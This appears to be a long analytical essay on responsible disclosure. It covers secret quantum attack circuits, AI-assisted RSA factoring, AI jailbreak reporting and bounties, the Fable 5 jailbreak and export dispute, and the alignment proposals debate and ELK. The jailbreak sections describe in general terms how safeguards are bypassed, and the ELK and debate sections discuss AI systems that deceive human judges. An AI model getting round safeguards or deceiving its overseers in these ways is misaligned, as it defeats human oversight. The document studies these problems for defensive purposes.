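Some cryptographers had doubts before anyone forged a proof. Simon (2026) wrote on pqc-forum, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, that he was usually sceptical of attacks that no existing computer can run and whose finders withhold the details. Marin Ivezic replied that for this kind of claim the proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review, but the forgery soon weakened that argument. Jeffrey Burdges saw "clearly no responsible disclosure concern here", because a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. He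 suspected that the proof was meant to attract attention and give Google time for further papers.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* objected more broadly that other researchers can search a published circuit for mistakes and improvements, whereas a proof lets them confirm only the claim its makers chose to prove. Google's team was highly credible, but less credible groups might later cite its example to avoid scrutiny. Symbolic Software called for independent teams to reproduce the estimates. It still advised its clients to design all new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because switching too early would require some extra engineering, while switching too late could permanently expose their secrets.

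Burdges's argument is strong, since an organization that can build a machine with half a million qubits can surely afford people to design its circuits. But it is incomplete, because better circuits also reduce the size of the machine needed. The first machine large enough to run Google's design might be too small to run an older one. Secrecy could then give defenders extra time, provided that nobody else found an equally good design before such a machine existed.

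### Matched in 63 days

By 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had posted his own circuits with complete code. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and up to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates | What its makers published |
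|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | a proof |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | a proof |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million used | the code for the forgery |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | the design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | the design and code |

The hardest part of adding two points is a division modulo a large prime. Programmers usually do this with an extended version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors, which tracks four large numbers at once. Schrottenloher's circuit first runs the basic method on two numbers and records only the choices it makes. It then replays those choices on another pair of numbers to complete the division. The record takes little more space than two of the large numbers, and the circuit no longer needs a separate multiplication.

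Craig Gidney, who had designed Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that he had planned to publish the circuits openly, as he had with similar work, but this time met resistance. He thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that a quantum computer capable of breaking cryptography will exist within years. In that case, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not switch to new cryptography in time, and publishing an attack could help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise, and the team didn't expect the circuits to stay secret for the rest of the year.

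A few months earlier, Google's team had published the main idea, a space-saving way to multiply numbers, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding two points, and Schrottenloher saw that the method could be used there. To keep the circuits secret, Google would have had to withhold the earlier paper too, along with any other work that used the same methods.

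Gidney now believes that announcing a secret makes it harder to keep, and he concludes, "We should just publish openly." The proof drew so much attention to a small field that people set up a public contest to design better circuits. They also learned from it that a solution existed, which is often the most useful hint, as Bernstein and Lange had found when they rebuilt the ROCA attack from its announcement. If quantum computers already existed, criminals would also have learned from the proof whom to threaten for the details.

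Other secrets of this kind may last longer than two months, since Google's earlier paper was an unusually good clue, but this one needed to last for years to be useful. Defenders also gained from Schrottenloher's paper, which includes a circuit that works for any prime, not only the convenient one behind Bitcoin's curve, and uses about 50% more Toffoli gates. Organizations that use other curves could now estimate their own risk from a design that anyone can check. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees with Gidney that the experiment failed. Ivezic sells advice on moving to post-quantum cryptography, but anyone can test this judgment against the two designs.

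### Two RSA records that anyone can check

Google needed an elaborate proof because it had no machine on which to demonstrate its attack. In September 2026, two researchers set records for factoring RSA numbers, and anyone can check their results by multiplying the factors. These numbers come from a contest that RSA Security opened in 1991. The previous record, set in 2020, was for an 829-bit number.

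On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits. Anyone could confirm the result with a single division, but Lu revealed almost nothing about his method and said he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had tried primes at random and reported that he had apparently not used AI. Random guessing would have been hopeless because there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, later reports credited GPUs and AI agents.

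Stephen Weis, who had announced Anthropic's attack on HAWK, broke the record again 16 days later by factoring the 896-bit number RSA-896. He published both prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The work took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's fuller account, adds that Claude adapted CADO-NFS, an existing factoring program, to run on GPUs, then managed the calculation on up to 2,048 of them whenever they were not needed for more important work. Weis promised further details but did not release the adapted program with the announcement.

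So neither researcher published everything, but what they withheld would help an attacker much less than what Google withheld. CADO-NFS is open-source software that runs the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring such numbers. Weis said Claude had not made the method itself meaningfully faster. An attacker would still have to move the program to GPUs themselves, though anyone with a similar AI model could probably do that.

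The numbers protected nobody's data, so publishing their factors did no direct harm. Keys in normal use have at least about 2,000 bits and are still too long to factor. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. But Weis warned that many organizations with large collections of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old devices may still use. The owners of those devices did not need to see the program to understand the warning. Publishing the program would have let more people confirm what resources the attack requires, but also saved attackers some work.

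### Weaknesses without a name

By November 2026, AI models were finding attacks on cryptography often enough that 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group, whose members include Boneh, Matthew Green and Christopher Peikert, advises on how to disclose a break and inform the people it affects. Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that people online were speculating about AI breakthroughs, although no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

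The group published its first assessment the next day. On 16 November, Anthropic had shared new results about lattices with several of its members. The most prominent was a quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematical basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, at the key sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks. The attack matters in theory because enlarging the keys would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

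CIRG advised organizations to continue moving to the NIST standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and prefer hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardize more alternatives. Because the alarming result was reviewed privately for two weeks, the public received an expert explanation along with it. Without that explanation, some organizations might have stopped migrating and stayed with elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.

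Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about the discoveries that the US government had mentioned on 2 December. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

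The statement does not name the affected algorithms, estimate the resources an attack would need or offer any proof. The case for secrecy may be stronger here than for Google's circuits, because the companies do not say that an attacker would need a quantum computer. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research, so others may find them too. For now, the public knows enough to start replacing older cryptography, but a company that uses RSA in one product and elliptic curves in another can't tell from the statement which to replace first.

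## Jailbreaks of deployed AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI are also vendors, and outsiders regularly find flaws in the AI models they sell. Companies that release powerful models add safeguards against misuse, usually in several layers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers (smaller AI systems that check conversations and block harmful ones), and searches its records for patterns of misuse. A jailbreak gets past such safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a specific behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

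A jailbreak resembles an attack on deployed cryptography because people already use the model, only the company can change its safeguards, and anyone who reads a working method can try it the same day. But while the flaws in Threema endangered its own users, with a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the victim may be a hospital that has never used the model. The hospital can't protect itself by switching to another product, so it gains less from an early public warning than Threema's users would have. The company may also feel less commercial pressure to fix the flaw quickly, because its customers aren't the victims.

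### A common system for reporting flaws

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 specialists in AI, security, law and policy that covers jailbreaks and other flaws in general-purpose AI, such as bad mental health advice. Researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom, so many report nothing. Others tell only one company, although its competitors' models often have the same flaw.

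The group's remedy begins with a standard report, in which the finder names the system, records the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the company policy that the output violates. The finder should also measure how often the model produces the bad output. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the company can learn little from a single screenshot about how serious the flaw is.

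The group also wants companies to offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke published rules for testing. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a careful tester may have to do both. The worry about legal action is reasonable, since NXP and Volkswagen both took researchers to court over flawed chips. The group drafted legal language that companies could adopt, and asked them to accept anonymous reports and to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

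The group also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report on to everyone who may need to act, including model developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time.

A cryptographer who finds a flaw in one product can write to its vendor, but a jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Albrecht and Paterson, who advise against intermediaries, might object to such a center, but it would help if it forwarded the full report, which the British body that handled the 2009 attack on SSH did not do.

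In July 2026 Zhu and her colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that prepares one report for many recipients. They developed it with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Its form has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and shows only those relevant to the flaw. At its release, the tool was a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Researchers built the common form themselves, but they need the companies to join before they can build the rest of the system.

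### What the companies allow

For now, people who find jailbreaks have to follow each company's own rules. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares these rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found jailbreaks and reported them to AI companies, so they know the process well but also have a personal interest in making it easier for researchers. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

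| Route | Who can use it | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | accepted applicants who sign an NDA | only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | anyone, without an NDA or payment | yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | accepted applicants who sign an NDA | only with OpenAI's express consent |
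| Google, feedback buttons in its products | any user | no process for agreeing on publication |

People who find other kinds of jailbreak in Anthropic's models can report them by email, but the terms are less clear. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes such reports but excludes tests of its models from its scope. The policy's safe harbor protects research done "in accordance with this Policy", so a person who tests a model's safeguards can't be sure that it applies. Anthropic's bug bounty terms, dated May 2026, also exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them.

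Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who never receives confirmation has to stay silent or risk losing the safe harbor. Project Zero introduced its 90-day limit to prevent this kind of delay.

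When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, its policy is to aim to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than software bugs, which might justify different treatment, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic sets no deadline for ordinary bugs in its own websites.

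OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions. Its NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and announced that only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would qualify after 27 July.

Google also pays for reports of flaws in its AI products, but not for reports of jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google encourages people to report jailbreaks through its products instead, and argues that a bounty is unsuitable because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback buttons, they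 had nowhere to describe a method, received no acknowledgement, and couldn't find out whether anyone had acted.

An email address for reporting jailbreaks helps little if nobody replies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies fear a written record of known dangers could help people sue them later. They have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also be due to an overworked safety team.

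Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who has signed one company's NDA may also be barred from warning the others. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them". Telegram's bounty contract, which forbade any publication, drew the same objection. A company can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without such terms, as Anthropic does in its newer program for Fable 5, although it set the program up only after a jailbreak had led the US government to intervene.

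### Amazon's report and the export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to help them find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, but said that Fable 5's safeguards made it suitable for the public.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials in a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Two people familiar with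 Amazon told Nolan that Jassy had also stressed his concern about other companies' models.

On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw both models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat. The Commerce Department then banned all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

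A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Amazon would not confirm the tests at first, telling the Washington Examiner only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers.

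People also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic played down this result because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

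Moussouris read the report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and reached a similar view. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted in their own code. She called the order "regulatory overreaction" and argued that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. *Feds freaked over Fable 5* reports that she and more than 100 other security leaders signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to reverse the order. She also denied that anyone had bypassed a safeguard.

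Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says Amazon's method got into this margin but gave no access to the hacking abilities that set the model apart. The safeguards had failed to block something they were supposed to block, but the failure may not have helped any attacker. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back on sale. Moussouris's reading also supports Anthropic's account, as does the government's eventual decision to let the models return.

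That took more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. In the meantime, security teams that used the models to protect their own software had also lost access.

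Jassy had a good reason to tell officials about a possible threat to national security, and Amazon's researchers had told Anthropic first. But officials heard about it by phone at most two days after the model's release, before Anthropic had a fix and before officials had an agreed way to judge how serious the threat was. A finder who wants to warn a government could reduce the risk of overreaction by sending it the same written report that the vendor receives and stating whether other available models can do the same thing.

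Anthropic has since proposed a way to make that judgment. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily the attacker can learn the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, so Amazon's finding would score 0 if Anthropic has described it correctly. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so it isn't a neutral judge of that case. Still, it is right to compare a jailbreak with existing tools, and outsiders can check the comparison by testing other models.

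The draft could encourage researchers to publish jailbreaks rather than report them privately. A method that is already public gets the highest score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if Anthropic uses the scores to decide what to fix first, a researcher who posts a jailbreak may get a faster response than one who reports it privately. Anthropic could correct for this by raising the scores of privately reported jailbreaks, since it can raise a calculated score but not lower it.

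### How well a company can repair a model

Because Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own servers, it was able to cut off every user's access within hours in June, and when the model came back, nobody had to install anything to get the new safeguards. By contrast, Threema's users had to update their apps, and Estonians had to update their ID cards one at a time. The shutdown also made the flaw safer to discuss, because nobody could try Amazon's method on Fable 5 by the time Anthropic summarized it in a public statement on 12 June.

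The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. It publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies, just as Infineon couldn't recall its chips by updating a website. The developer also can't force people who run those copies to use its classifiers.

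An embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model can still give the developer time to improve its next release and let companies that host the model add their own filters. It does nothing about copies that attackers already have, so a long delay is hard to justify for that model alone. The finder also has to consider hosted models that may share the weakness, because publishing as soon as the open-weight developer has done what it can might expose a competitor that doesn't know about the problem.

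Even on a hosted model, a fix may leave much of the weakness in place. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, and repeated failures give Anthropic more chances to detect the person. Anthropic also says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. But cryptographers would not consider a login protocol fixed if it still accepted one forged login in 100.

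Anthropic acknowledges that its fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had argued that the company could not stop the behavior without making its models less useful for finding and testing bugs. Threema's engineers faced a much easier choice, because a login protocol can keep attackers out without blocking legitimate users.

Other jailbreaks will probably appear, since Anthropic itself thinks no company can make a model fully resistant to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, testers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple methods that were already public. Threema's first fix was also incomplete, but the company could then remove the underlying flaw by replacing its login protocol. AI companies don't yet have an equivalent replacement for a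 model's safeguards.

This makes it difficult to say when an embargo should end. A researcher who promises to wait until the company has fixed the weakness may never get to publish, but if the researcher publishes as soon as the company blocks one input, readers may find a variation that still works. Setting a fixed publication date avoids an indefinite wait. The researcher can also reduce the risk of readers finding a working variation by testing close variations of the jailbreak before publishing and reporting any that succeed to the company.

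The wait before publishing a hacking jailbreak may not need to be long, because a jailbreak that helps find software flaws can become less important as public tools catch up. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Instructions for making a chemical weapon don't become harmless in this way, and a published attack on a cipher tends to become more dangerous as others improve it.

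Some safeguards resemble candidate schemes more than deployed ones. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed. A jailbreak of such a classifier endangers nobody at first, and the company can still change the design. NIST would want the attack posted publicly. But if Anthropic later released a similar classifier, a published jailbreak might work against it from the first day, and the company would have had no independent rival designs to choose instead. Private testing therefore makes more sense here than it did for SIKE or HAWK, provided that the company later reveals how well the classifier performed.

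### For and against publishing the details

Some people publish jailbreaks without waiting at all. Soon after Fable 5's release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed online to have bypassed the model's safeguards and posted what Pliny said were its internal instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless reported the bypass as fact.

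Readers could not easily tell who was right, because a jailbreak is harder to check than the factors of an RSA number. Someone has to obtain the forbidden output, and an expert then has to decide whether it is accurate and offers more than a search engine would. Few people can do this safely for a chemical weapon. Publishing a jailbreak therefore leads to less useful checking than publishing an attack on a candidate scheme, and it exposes more people to harm.

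There are serious arguments for publishing jailbreaks. The usual case for full disclosure applies, since a company may ignore a private report, as SpaceXAI apparently did. Publication also lets other developers test their own models and helps customers and governments judge how much to trust a company's safety claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to grade them low. When the only official route requires permanent silence, some finders will post on social media instead. Shayne Longpre, lead author of the 2025 proposal, called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in an article reproduced by MIT Media Lab.

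The argument against publishing a jailbreak is strongest while it still works. An attacker needs no special equipment to try it, and possible victims can do little with the details. It may also work on other companies' models, which a fix for one model won't protect. If a model has written accurate instructions for a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous even after the company blocks the jailbreak that produced them.

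These objections apply much more to some information than to the rest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers alert governments and other affected companies during the embargo. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade reports, warn all the affected companies at once and set a limited embargo.

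As with ROCA, outsiders may be able to rebuild an attack from its announcement, and a jailbreak may take far less work to reconstruct than a factoring attack. Researchers should therefore withhold even a summary of the method until the main affected companies have had time to respond. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse could publish how many serious jailbreaks were reported to each company and how long each company took to fix them. This would put pressure on slow companies without helping anyone reproduce an attack.

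## Debate and ELK: public criticism of untested alignment proposals

Jailbreaks work against models that people already use, but researchers also find flaws in alignment proposals that may never have been used to train a deployed model. Critics of two well-known proposals, debate and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), published their objections, much as cryptanalysts do with candidate schemes. But it is harder to tell when an alignment proposal has been broken, and who relies on it, than it is for a cryptographic scheme.

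### How debate is supposed to work

Companies train AI models partly by having people judge the models' answers, but this stops working when a task is too hard for people to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having a second AI help people judge. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing. Training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

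"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where somebody should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

The same approach can work for enormous calculations. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. She also has to say how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to add and subtract in each round, then check whether the last number is prime.

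Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge without debaters can only check answers that come with a short proof. But the result assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, and to know that in the primes example, he would have to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real models to solve every such problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also questions this starting point and argues that research on debate should focus on what models can learn.

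The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate needed extensive testing before anyone could trust it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people about physics problems. Christiano had also helped write the original proposal. He and Barnes kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. For example, they added a form of cross-examination so that a debater could not make a vague statement and later claim to have meant something else.

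They could not fix what they called the obfuscated argument problem, which they illustrated with RSA-2048, a number from the same contest as RSA-260. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. An honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, so at least one of the two statements must be false. But anyone who could reliably identify a false statement, round after round, could factor RSA-2048.

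The dishonest debater can likewise insist that some step of the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, they will probably all be correct. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool anyone for long, because the judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every question they had been studying.

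Distrusting long arguments wouldn't help, because honest ones can be long too. Two of their honest examples had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 30 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 74%.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a debate in two situations, when the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw and when it is so robust that only many flaws could overturn it. They thought many important decisions fit neither description.

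Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the debate proposal, commented on drafts of their post. He and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding was how often people could create the problem in ordinary language.

### The 2025 reply

Irving also helped write the main reply. In 2024 he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras had avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. This gives up much of the benefit of debate because the full argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

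A year later Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one of them for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
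4. They continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false one. Now he can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, and she gains almost nothing from her trick.

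The main theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by less than some small amount ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than half of ε. An argument with ten independent steps that must all be correct is far from stable. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 95%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 60%. The same change would barely affect the conclusion of an argument that needs only a majority of many independent pieces of evidence.

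If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response to it, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is over 96%.

If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still keep her from gaining by lying, on average, but he can also defeat her when she is honest and her argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell long, correct arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol can reject both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't settle some questions even when both debaters know the answer. Mathematical proofs are one example, since a single wrong step can ruin them, and the researchers suggest having a computer check those instead.

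The protocol also faces practical obstacles. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure used to construct him because it needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find him some other way. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. For ten claims, this factor is about a million. Alice can make an argument stable by adding independent evidence, but the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent.

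According to a footnote in the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error, which three researchers found and fixed before joining as authors. The first version appeared in June 2025, so the error may have been public for up to 13 months. The mistaken attack on RYDE lasted 16 days, but RYDE's designers had an immediate reason to check the attack because they had a candidate to defend.

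*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this protocol for the same class of problems. In the new version, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers meet that test, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she claims only 50 papers, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him object that such an argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

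Each paper may itself need a debate, and so on. With five such levels, Bob catches a lie in about one in a thousand debates, while checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for individual verdicts. If every claim in an argument has to be true, their method is no faster than checking them all. These results make Barnes and Christiano's informal worry precise and show that a substantially better protocol would need another way to learn about human judgment.

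### ELK and the search for counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, made attacking proposals part of its research method. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The system's predictor must have some information about the theft, because it correctly predicts the false picture. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training another component, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" honestly.

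The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would do well on those cases. One is an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, and the training data can't reliably cover those cases. If people mislabel some easy cases, training will even favor the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

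Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better strategy as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the training could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation only has to be possible, however unlikely. The builder then changes the strategy, and the game continues until the breaker runs out of counterexamples.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample the Center had listed so far. Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only a little.

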